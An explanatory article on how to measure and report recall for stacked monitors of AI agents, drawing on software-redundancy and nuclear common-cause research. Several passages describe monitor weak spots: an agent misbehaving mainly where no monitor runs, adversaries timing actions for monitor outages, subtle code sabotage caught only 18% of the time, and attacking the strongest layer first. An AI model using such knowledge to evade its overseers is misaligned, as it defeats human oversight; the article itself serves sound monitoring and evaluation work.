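# Reporting Component Recall and Combined Recall in Layered AI Monitoring

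## Stacked monitors and the different ways to count what they catch

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as writing and running code, searching files and calling other programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Developers therefore use monitors to check their agents and customers' conversations with their models. A monitor is any program, model or person that examines an AI system's activity and flags what looks harmful or unauthorised. Each monitor or stage of review is called a layer when a system has several. A bad case is an episode that the system should catch, such as an agent copying passwords it has no permission to use, or a user coaxing a model into planning a cyberattack. A monitor's recall is the share of bad cases it catches.

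A layered system has several recall figures, where a single monitor has one, because "catching" a case can mean that a monitor flags it, that the flag survives the next check, or that a person takes action. The figures also differ because the pool of cases in the denominator changes from layer to layer.

A typical system starts with a lightweight filter on all traffic. This is often a probe, a small classifier that takes as its input the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Next, a language-model monitor reads the text of the request, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. Automated triage then discards weak alerts and summarises the others, and people examine what remains. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists much the same sequence for the company's internal traffic: activation probes,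 a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to piece together a generic developer's pipeline, with automated monitors, a second stage that filters and summarises, and a human audit that examines a minority of cases in depth. According to an Anthropic risk report among its sources, people review roughly thirty summaries a week.

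### Why developers stack monitors

The main reason is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, notes that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. A probe avoids most of that expense because the monitored model has already computed the activations, and only the small classifier has to be run in addition. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at about a factor of a million.

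Probes use less computing than language-model monitors but catch less. McKenzie and colleagues tested both on conversations that could lead to significant harm, a broader class than misbehaviour. When each monitor was set to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the risky ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to act on its own where a false alarm would block a customer. But if a false alarm only triggers a second automated check, it uses just a little more computing, so a developer can run the first filter at a much looser setting. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probes caught substantially more at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40%.

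If the filter in a two-layer stack uses *a* units of compute per case, the second monitor uses *b*, and the filter passes on a fraction *e* of the traffic, the average compute per case is *a* + *e* × *b*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a stack that Anthropic uses to guard against jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per case as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The stack therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the filter accounted for about 77% of that. The whole redesign cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold cut by itself, so stacking roughly halved the compute.

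Some developers run the compute-intensive layer on all activity of a given kind. According to *Exstill* (2026), which includes a survey of how the large companies screen their traffic, OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring on all tool-using activity of its Astra model in external deployment, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. Human attention is harder to scale than computing, and no developer could have people read everything.

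### Parallel and series wiring

The same layers can catch very different numbers of bad cases depending on how a developer connects them. In a parallel system, every layer examines all the traffic and any one of them can raise an alert, so a bad case escapes only if every layer misses it. In a series system, each layer after the first examines only what the previous layer passes on, so a bad case escapes if any layer misses it. The parallel system has higher recall, but it must run every layer on all the traffic, and the layers' false alarms add up. The series system requires less processing and raises fewer false alarms.

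The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues describe is a pure series. Everything goes through the light classifier, and only what it flags goes on to the heavier one, which decides whether to block. Because the heavier classifier never sees an attack that the light one misses, the designers set the first threshold so that the light classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets, and accepted many false alarms in return.

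Kramár and colleagues combine the parallel and series designs. Their probe scores each prompt, clearing it if the score is below a lower threshold and flagging it if the score is above an upper one. A language model judges the prompts in between. The probe can therefore raise an alert alone, as in a parallel system, and can also exclude a prompt from further review, as in a series. With the language model judging under a tenth of the prompts, the pair had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The error measure also weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so the lower error does not show that recall improved.

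The designer's main setting is the width of the middle band. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of classifiers that can run on ordinary processors, states that a wider band sends more cases upward, which costs more but reduces misses.

McKenzie and colleagues combined their layers differently, by sending the cases on which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaging the two scores. All other cases kept the probe's score. With averaging, a low score from one layer can cancel a high score from the other, so the system may pass a case that one layer alone would have flagged. The recall of such a system therefore can't be calculated from the recall of its parts and has to be measured by testing the assembled system.

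### The measures on one example

In this example, a filter and a language-model monitor both run on the same 1,000 bad cases. The filter flags 300 and the monitor flags 900, with 290 flagged by both. The filter alone therefore catches 10, the monitor alone catches 610, and both miss the remaining 90. Human reviewers then uphold 80% of the true flags and act on every flag they uphold. To measure false alarms, the example also includes 99,000 harmless cases from the same week's traffic, of which the parallel system flags 990. The reviewers have time to check 950 flags.

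| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component recall | bad cases a layer flags when it examines all of them ÷ all bad cases | filter 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%; monitor 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Stage recall | bad cases a layer flags or passes on ÷ bad cases that reach it | monitor behind the filter: 290 ÷ 300 = 97% |
| Combined recall | bad cases that at least one layer flags ÷ all bad cases | in parallel: (300 + 900 − 290) ÷ 1,000 = 91% |
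| Unique catches | bad cases that one layer flags and every other layer misses | filter 300 − 290 = 10; monitor 900 − 290 = 610 |
| Leave-one-out recall | bad cases the remaining layers flag ÷ all bad cases | in parallel: 90% without the filter; 30% without the monitor |
| Correlated misses | bad cases that all layers miss, compared with the number chance would produce | 90, against 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 70 |
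| Coverage | activity the monitors examine ÷ all activity | 100% |
| End-to-end recall | bad cases that someone finally recognises and acts on ÷ all bad cases | 910 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000 = 72.8% in parallel; 290 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000 = 23.2% in series |
| False-positive rate | harmless cases the system flags ÷ all harmless cases | 990 ÷ 99,000 = 1% |
| Precision | bad cases among the flags ÷ all flags | 910 ÷ 1,900 = 48% |
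| Alert budget | flags that reviewers can examine in a given time | 950 a week |

Combined recall is the right measure when layers run in parallel and a flag from any layer counts as an alert. When they run in series, a flag from the filter only sends a case to the next layer, so the useful measure is the share of bad cases that every automated layer flags and that therefore reach a reviewer. That share is the product of the stage recalls. The filter comes first, so its stage recall equals its component recall of 30%. Multiplying 0.30 by the second layer's stage recall of 0.967 gives 29%. The same two layers therefore send the reviewer 910 bad cases in parallel and 290 in series.

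A mixed system's recall falls between the two. Suppose the filter raises an alert on its 300 cases without help, clears 200 others as safe, and sends the remaining 500 to the monitor. If the monitor flags 460 of those, the system catches 760, or 76%. That is 150 fewer than the parallel system catches. The monitor would have flagged those 150, but the filter cleared them first, so they would not appear in the monitor's record.

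In a series system, leave-one-out recall depends on whether a layer is removed or fails. If a developer removes the filter and sends all traffic to the monitor, the share of bad cases that reach the reviewer rises from 29% to 90%, but the system uses much more compute. If the filter stays in place but stops flagging anything, the monitor receives nothing and the share falls to zero. In a parallel system, the share is 90% in both cases.

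End-to-end recall is the share of bad cases that fall within the monitored activity, times the share of those that reach a reviewer, times the share of those that the reviewer upholds and acts on. Each additional step adds another factor. If automated triage came before the reviewer and kept 90% of the true flags, the parallel system's recall would drop from 72.8% to 65.5%.

Coverage enters this product only indirectly, because it measures the share of activity that is monitored, while end-to-end recall depends on the share of bad cases that occur in monitored activity. The two shares are equal if bad cases are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, but an agent that could tell the difference might misbehave mainly where no monitor runs. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 99.9% coverage for its internal coding traffic, which is very high but doesn't describe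 other kinds of work. If a fifth of the bad cases in the example fell outside the monitors' reach and the layers performed as before on the rest, end-to-end recall with the layers in parallel would be 58.2%.

A case that a developer "acts on" counts towards recall even when the response comes too late to prevent harm, so the developer has to report the delay separately. Carlucci and colleagues point out that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring of their internal agents as running after a session ends, which means a warning about a piece of code may arrive after the code has been merged.

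The 72.8% figure also assumes that reviewers examine every flag. With 1,900 flags and a budget of 950, they examine half. If they pick at random, they will examine 455 of the 910 true flags and uphold 364, which halves end-to-end recall to 36.4% even though no automated layer has gotten worse. Ranking the flags well would recover part of the loss.

### How either kind of figure can hide a weak layer

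If the developer of the series system published only that the language-model monitor flags 97% of the bad cases it receives, the figure would be correct, but it would leave out that the system delivers only 29% of all bad cases to its reviewer. The 97% excludes the 700 bad cases that the filter dropped, 610 of which the monitor would have flagged. An audit of the monitor's inputs would find only ten misses, so the system would appear to work very well. The 97% is even higher than the monitor's component recall of 90%, because the bad cases that the filter passes on happen to be easier than average for the monitor to flag.

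Reversing the order makes the weak layer visible. If the monitor runs first and the filter second, and each classifies any given case as it did before, the system still catches the same 290 cases. The stage recalls are now 90% for the monitor and 290 ÷ 900, or 32%, for the filter, because their denominators have changed. This order also requires far more computing.

Publishing component recall instead would not show how well the whole system performs. In a separate test on all 1,000 cases, the monitor's recall is 90%. This is a fair measure of the monitor, but the full system withholds most of those cases from it. A similar gap exists in practice. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned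 model might take. Anthropic does not report how many of those transcripts reach human review, and later filters can discard some that the monitors flagged.

A figure for the whole system, by contrast, can hide a weak layer. The parallel system's 91% is also correct, but it doesn't show that the filter misses 70% of bad cases and adds only one percentage point to what the monitor catches alone. It also leaves out human review, because the count stops before review begins. The reviewer wrongly dismisses 182 true flags, about twice the number of bad cases that both automated layers miss, so a developer with money for one improvement should probably start with human review.

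The 91% figure also doesn't show how much the system would catch without its best monitor. Two monitors that each catch 70% of bad cases, and whose misses are independent, together catch the same 91%, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the cases. If either one is removed, the other still catches 70%. In the running example, removing the language-model monitor leaves a system that catches 30%.

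## Why combined recall depends on whether layers miss the same cases

Two monitors with 70% recall reach 91% together only if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one gives no information about whether the other misses too. If both miss exactly the same cases, the pair still catches only 70%. If they never miss the same case, the pair catches everything. Each monitor's recall is 70% in all three situations, so a developer can't work out combined recall from the component figures alone.

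### The independence formula and the limits without it

With independent misses, the chance that a bad case escapes every layer of a parallel system is the product of the layers' miss rates, where a miss rate is one minus recall. For layers with recalls r₁, r₂, … rₙ:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

By this formula, three layers that each catch 80% of cases would together catch 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The combined miss rate shrinks quickly with each added layer, which makes stacking mediocre layers look very attractive.

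Unless the layers are assumed to miss cases independently, their individual recalls give only upper and lower limits on combined recall. A parallel system catches at least as much as its best layer and at most the sum of the layers' recalls, capped at 100%. A series system catches only the bad cases that every layer flags, so its recall can't exceed the weakest layer's. Its recall is lowest when no two layers miss the same case, because each miss then removes a different case. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the miss rates, or zero if that is negative.

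| System | Lowest possible | With independent misses | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, parallel | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Running example, series | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Three 80% layers, parallel | 80% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Three 80% layers, series | 40% | 51.2% | 80% |

The range of possible combined recall is wide where stacking layers looks most useful. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of three layers with 80% recall will expect 0.8% of bad cases to escape, but up to 20% could escape if the layers all miss the same cases.

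### Covariance between two layers

For two layers, one more number settles the matter. Give each bad case a 1 if the filter misses it and a 0 if not, and do the same for the monitor. The averages of the two columns are the miss rates, m₁ and m₂. Multiplying the columns row by row leaves a 1 only where both layers miss, so the average of the products is the joint miss rate. An average of products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

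share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same identity for two programs in a protection system, such as one that shuts down an industrial plant when either program orders it. The programs are wired in parallel, so the system fails only when both fail on the same input.

In the running example, both layers miss 90 of the 1,000 bad cases, compared with the 70 expected if their misses were independent, so the covariance is 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02. The correlation lowers combined recall only slightly, from 93% to 91%, but it removes two-thirds of the cases that only the filter would catch. Of the 100 cases that the monitor misses, this filter flags 10, while one with independent misses would flag 30.

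In series, where both layers must flag a case, the same covariance raises combined recall. The share of cases that both layers flag is r₁ × r₂ plus the covariance, or 0.27 + 0.02 = 29%. This is higher than under independence because layers that tend to miss the same cases also tend to catch the same cases. When covariance is positive, the independence formula therefore overestimates recall for parallel wiring and underestimates it for series wiring.

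A test also has to be large enough to show that the overlap is real. If these two layers' misses were unrelated, the number of joint misses in 1,000 cases would vary around 70 with a standard deviation of a little over 4, so 90 is very unlikely to be chance. In a test of 100 cases, nine joint misses against an expected seven could easily be chance.

### Hard cases

Misses can be correlated even when different teams build the layers without contact. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that the programs will have different faults, and a voter takes the majority output. In their model, an input's difficulty is the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. The model applies to monitoring if "program"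 is replaced with "monitor built by a given method" and "failure" with "miss".

Suppose a developer picks two monitors at random from everything the method could produce, and shows them a case with difficulty θ. Each misses it with probability θ, and both miss it with probability θ². For that one case, the misses are independent. Across all cases, the share that both miss is the average of θ², and

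average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the monitors' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a case would equal the squared average. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, is never negative, and it is zero only if all cases are equally hard. A miss by one monitor suggests that the case is hard, so the other monitor is more likely to miss it too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

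The gap between actual combined recall and the recall expected under independence grows when cases vary more in difficulty. Suppose that 90% of bad cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that two layers each catch 95% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, with independent misses within each group. Each layer's component recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%, so its miss rate is 13.5%. If misses were independent across all bad cases, both layers would miss 0.135² = 1.8% of them. They actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.3%, almost all of them hard cases. Combined recall is therefore 91.7%, not 98.2%.

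Adding more layers of the same kind does little to close the gap.

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 5.9% |

It would take 17 such layers to reach the 1.8% that the formula gives for two. Eckhardt and Lee worked out a comparable case for majority voting, with programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. They needed 17 programs to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but five would be enough if the programs failed independently. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they chose a distribution they thought reasonable, and the number of extra programs is only illustrative.

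Layers can have low miss rates without being independent. If two monitors miss the same 1% of cases, all in one narrow class of attack, the second adds nothing to combined recall. Two monitors that each miss 40% of cases are independent if each has the same chance of a miss on every case.

The overlap also depends on which cases the developer tests. If the test set contained only easy cases, the two layers in the example would each have 95% recall, their misses would be uncorrelated, and combined recall would be 99.75%. The developer would not learn that the same layers catch 91.7% of bad cases when a tenth of those cases are hard.

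Reporting recall separately for each class of case helps with this. Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance into a part that comes from differences between classes and a part that comes from correlation within each class. A developer can remove the error from the first part by multiplying the layers' miss rates within each class and then averaging over the classes. In the example, this gives the correct 8.3% using only each layer's recall on easy and hard cases. If some positive correlation remains within the classes, the true joint miss rate will be higher than the calculated one, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators treat the result as a limit on the reliability anyone can claim.

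### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each input now has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the joint miss rate becomes

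average of (θA × θB) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer cases than independence predicts.

Replacing one of the two layers in the example with a layer that catches 95% of hard cases and about 85.6% of easy ones leaves each layer's component recall at 86.5%. The share of cases that both layers miss falls from 8.3% to 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.144 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.1%, which is lower than the 1.8% for independent layers.

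Adding a much weaker layer can leave fewer missed cases than adding a near-copy of the first. A layer that catches 60% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones has a component recall of only 59%, yet the pair misses 6.3%. A developer who chose the second layer by component recall would pick the one with 86.5% and miss more. However, a layer that catches 20% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones still beats the original on hard cases, but is so weak overall that the pair misses 9.9%. Littlewood and colleagues make the same general point, that a designer has to weigh how different two methods are against how good each one is.

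It is less clear whether real systems ever do better than independence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative result came from a rather contrived case. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. But even when the correlation is positive, a layer from each of two methods will on average miss less than two layers from the same method, provided the methods are equally good on average and differ in which cases they handle badly.

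### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

The best-known experimental test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it among themselves. The program takes simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

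The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. A University of Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a University of California at Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Running the Irvine program in parallel with the Virginia program would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures.

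The students had made similar mistakes without copying. For example, more than one of them checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate N-version programming, disputed the result with his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the problem was small, that Knight and Leveson had imposed no proper development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment with six programs. Among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, they found only one identical pair.

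Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults can't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no statistical test of joint failures. The reply seems to answer the criticism of method well, but the objection about scale is stronger. Knight and Leveson accepted that every university experiment, including theirs, had limitations, and they claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had studied.

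A second experiment made it harder to attribute the earlier result to Knight and Leveson's method. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities, and Kelly was one of the researchers. Knight and Leveson report that the development method was close to the one used at UCLA, and that the researchers again rejected independence after running 921,000 test inputs.

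In the original experiment, redundancy still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004% for a majority vote of three. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

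Ron and colleagues tested programs written by models and found that using a different agent reduced shared failures only modestly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These results show that a change of supplier is weak evidence of independence, but they don't measure how much two AI monitors' misses overlap, because writing programs is a different task from judging an agent's behaviour.

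Shared failures are easier to measure in monitors than in safety-critical software because monitors fail far more often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. But a monitor that misses a tenth of bad cases will miss 100 in a test of 1,000, which is enough for a developer to count how many of those the other layers also miss.

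### The beta factor

Safety engineers face the same problem with physical equipment. Backup pumps or generators can fail together because they share a design, an environment or a maintenance crew, and engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables every component in the group. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β) × Q, and a common part, β × Q. For two redundant components, the probability that both fail is then approximately

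[(1 − β) × Q]² + β × Q

If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance of two such pumps failing together would be one in a million if their failures were independent. With an illustrative β of 5%, common-cause failures raise that chance to 51 in a million. A third pump lowers it only to 50 in a million, because adding identical backups cannot reduce it below β × Q.

In the example with easy and hard cases, a β of about 0.59 gives the correct miss rate for two layers, 8.3%. For five layers, the same β gives 8.0%, but the correct rate is 5.9%. With a beta factor, every shared cause defeats all the layers at once, whereas in the example each extra layer catches a tenth of the hard cases that reach it. An estimate from pairs of layers will therefore tend to overstate the miss rate of larger stacks of this kind.

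Other assumptions fit monitoring less well. The handbook notes that the usual common-cause models give every component in a group the same reliability, so they can't represent a filter that misses 70% of cases alongside a monitor that misses 10%. A beta factor also can't represent layers whose weaknesses offset each other. It is probably most useful as a rough allowance for shared misses when a developer has similar layers and no overlap data.

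Nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models. The NRC uses alpha factors, which give the probability that a failure event in a group involves exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Analysts estimate these from records of real failures. In one recorded event, at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, electric and turbine-driven backup pumps both failed because of their packing, the seal around the shaft. Similarly, two monitors that run on different models could fail together if both read a log that omits the harmful action.

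### The figures needed to reconstruct combined recall

Two layers divide the bad cases into four groups: those that both layers flag, those that only the first flags, those that only the second flags, and those that neither flags. The four shares add up to 100%, so three numbers are enough to determine them all, such as the two component recalls and the share that both layers miss. Combined recall gives only the share that both miss, so the other three shares can't be calculated from it. The 91% in the running example could also come from one layer with 91% recall and another that never flags a bad case.

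With three layers, knowing every component recall and pairwise overlap isn't enough to determine combined recall. Suppose layers A, B and C each miss half of the bad cases, and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as it would if their misses were independent. At least two arrangements of misses fit those figures, and they give different combined recalls.

| Bad cases | Missed by, in one arrangement | Missed by, in another |
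|---|---|---|
| First quarter | A, B and C | no layer |
| Second quarter | A only | A and B |
| Third quarter | B only | A and C |
| Fourth quarter | C only | B and C |
| Combined recall in parallel | 75% | 100% |

The independence formula gives 87.5%, which is wrong for both. Calculating combined recall requires the share of cases that all three layers miss. Fully describing how the misses of *n* layers overlap requires 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers, which is seven for three layers and 31 for five.

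A developer can keep all of these in one table, with a row for each test case, a column for each layer's verdict and a column for the class of case. Anyone with the table can calculate component recall, unique catches, every overlap and combined recall under parallel or series wiring. To fill in the table, the developer must run every layer on every test case, including cases an earlier filter would normally drop.

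## Recall when the strongest layer fails or is targeted

A table of every layer's verdict on every test case shows how the layers perform on the cases the developer chose. Anyone trying to get past the monitors, whether a user planning a cyberattack or an agent doing something its developer has forbidden, can produce different cases. Combined recall on the test set is a poor guide to what the system will catch when that happens, or when one of its layers isn't working.

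### Recall and the mix of cases

Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and usually define it as the share of people with a disease who test positive. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that this definition doesn't specify which people. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity is 97% in a study that takes its infected patients from a hospital clinic, but 72% in the general population, where more infected people are borderline cases.

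Monitors show gaps of this size too. In *ToolSafe* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o checked an agent's tool calls and caught 96% of the harmful ones in one test set. It caught 60% in another built around prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into text the agent reads.

The format of the test cases can also affect recall. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own layered defence on 5,000 records, about two-thirds of which were texts placed inside one of five stock templates. When the same texts were tested both ways, the defence caught 98% with a template and 86% without one. Changing the proportion of templated records would therefore change the defence's recall even if the defence stayed the same.

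Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, ran the same attacks against agents built on eight different models, with one monitor watching them all. The monitor had eight fixed rules, each looking for a particular sequence of tool calls. It caught 75% of attacks on the agent that used a DeepSeek model and 6% on the one that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang's explanation is that if each rule detects one pattern, the recall of *n* rules can't exceed the share of attacks that follow the *n* most common patterns:

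recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A short list of rules works well when most attacks follow a few patterns, but badly when attacks are spread over many. New rules derived from the Gemini attacks didn't raise recall. Zhang estimated each pattern's share of attacks from those the monitor had missed, so this explanation is less certain than the recall figures. The limitation of short rule lists doesn't apply to a language-model monitor, which has no fixed list of patterns.

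### Leave-one-out recall

When a layer of a parallel system stops working, the system loses that layer's unique catches and nothing else:

leave-one-out recall = combined recall − (unique catches ÷ all bad cases)

In the running example, this gives a recall of 91% − 1% = 90% without the filter and 91% − 61% = 30% without the monitor, so most of the combined recall depends on the monitor. Both layers flag 290 of the 910 cases that the system catches. Only one layer flags each of the other 620, so the system would miss those cases if that layer failed.

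Removing one layer at a time can also overstate a system's resilience. Suppose the developer adds a second language-model monitor that flags the same 900 cases as the first. Neither monitor has any unique catches, so recall stays at 91% if either one stops, and the lowest leave-one-out figure rises from 30% to 90%. The second monitor helps if only one of them crashes. But if both run on the same underlying model and a faulty update disables that model, recall still falls to 30%. A developer should therefore also test what happens when layers that share a model or a log fail together.

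The effect of an outage depends on who is producing the bad cases. If the monitor is down 2% of the time and bad cases occur at random times, average recall in the original system is 0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 30% = 89.8%, about 1 percentage point lower than with no outages. But if an adversary can tell when the monitor is down and is willing to wait for an outage, recall on that adversary's bad cases is 30%.

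Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a similar point about attackers who strike only when their chances of success are good enough. More patient attackers succeed more often, so the success rate depends on the attackers' patience as well as the defences. Brown and Cox conclude that fixed probabilities suit earthquakes and equipment failures, but not people who choose when and where to act.

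### Recall by kind of case

Suppose the 1,000 bad cases consist of 800 episodes of unauthorised access, 150 data leaks and 50 acts of subtle sabotage in code. With both layers running in parallel, the system catches 98% of the unauthorised access, 78% of the leaks and 18% of the sabotage. Combined recall is the average of these figures, weighted by each kind's share of the cases:

0.80 × 98% + 0.15 × 78% + 0.05 × 18% = 91%

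The developer's test set determines the weights, but an adversary can change them. If half of the bad cases were accidents in the original proportions and half were deliberate sabotage, recall would be 0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 18% = 54.5%. An adversary who commits only sabotage faces 18% recall. No mix of the three kinds can make recall lower, because a weighted average can't be less than its smallest component.

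*Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models airport screening with a separate detection rate for each combination of screening devices and method of attack, and the attacker picks the method. A developer can make a similar table of detection rates for monitors, with a column for each layer that might fail. The figures below show one possible breakdown of the running example that is consistent with all its totals.

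| Kind of case | Cases | Both layers working | Filter out | Monitor out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 800 | 98% | 98% | 34% |
| Data leaks | 150 | 78% | 76% | 14% |
| Sabotage | 50 | 18% | 8% | 14% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 91% | 90% | 30% |

Worst-case recall is the lowest recall in the table across every kind of case and every single-layer failure. Here it is 8%, for sabotage when the filter has failed. When both layers are working, the lowest recall is 18%.

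The filter raises recall on the 50 sabotage cases from 8% to 18% because it flags five that the monitor misses. In the bottom row, removing the filter lowers recall by only one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at that row might reasonably switch it off to save computing.

Connecting the same two layers in series, so that a case reaches a reviewer only if both flag it, would make sabotage even harder to catch. Both layers flag only two of the 50 cases, so 4% would reach a reviewer.

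Human review can add another weak spot. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) warns that a system which investigates only high-value targets lets an attacker go after moderate-value ones. In the example, reviewers have time for only half of the parallel system's flags. If they rank sabotage flags last, they will not examine the nine correct ones, and end-to-end recall for sabotage will be zero.

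### Games between attackers and defenders

The argument for looking at the minimum comes from game theory. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, describe the defender's task as finding the best strategy against an optimal attack. The defender therefore has to judge each arrangement by how it performs against the attacker's best response.

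Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, analyzed how the arrangement of components affects this contest. A series system fails if any component fails, so the attacker can concentrate on the one that is easiest to defeat, while the defender has to protect them all. In one of Hausken's examples, with two components that both sides value equally as a system, the attacker spends twice as much as the defender for each unit of effort. The attacker still has the larger net gain, 7/27 of the system's value against the defender's 4/27. In a parallel system, the advantage switches to the defender, because the attacker has to defeat every component.

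In a parallel system, the strongest layer may be the first target. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, Azaiez and Bier (2004) consider an attacker who attacks the components one at a time and gives up if any attempt fails. If every attempt takes the same resources, the attacker uses the fewest by starting with the strongest component, because this shows early whether the attack is hopeless.

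Applying this to the running example means treating each layer's recall as its chance of stopping an attack and counting each attempt as one unit of effort. An attacker who starts with the monitor gets past it 10% of the time and only then has to attempt the filter, so the expected effort is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. Starting with the filter takes an expected 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7. A defender who wants attacks to take as much effort as possible should therefore reinforce the monitor first, because every attacker would face the extra effort there, while only one in ten would face any added at the filter.

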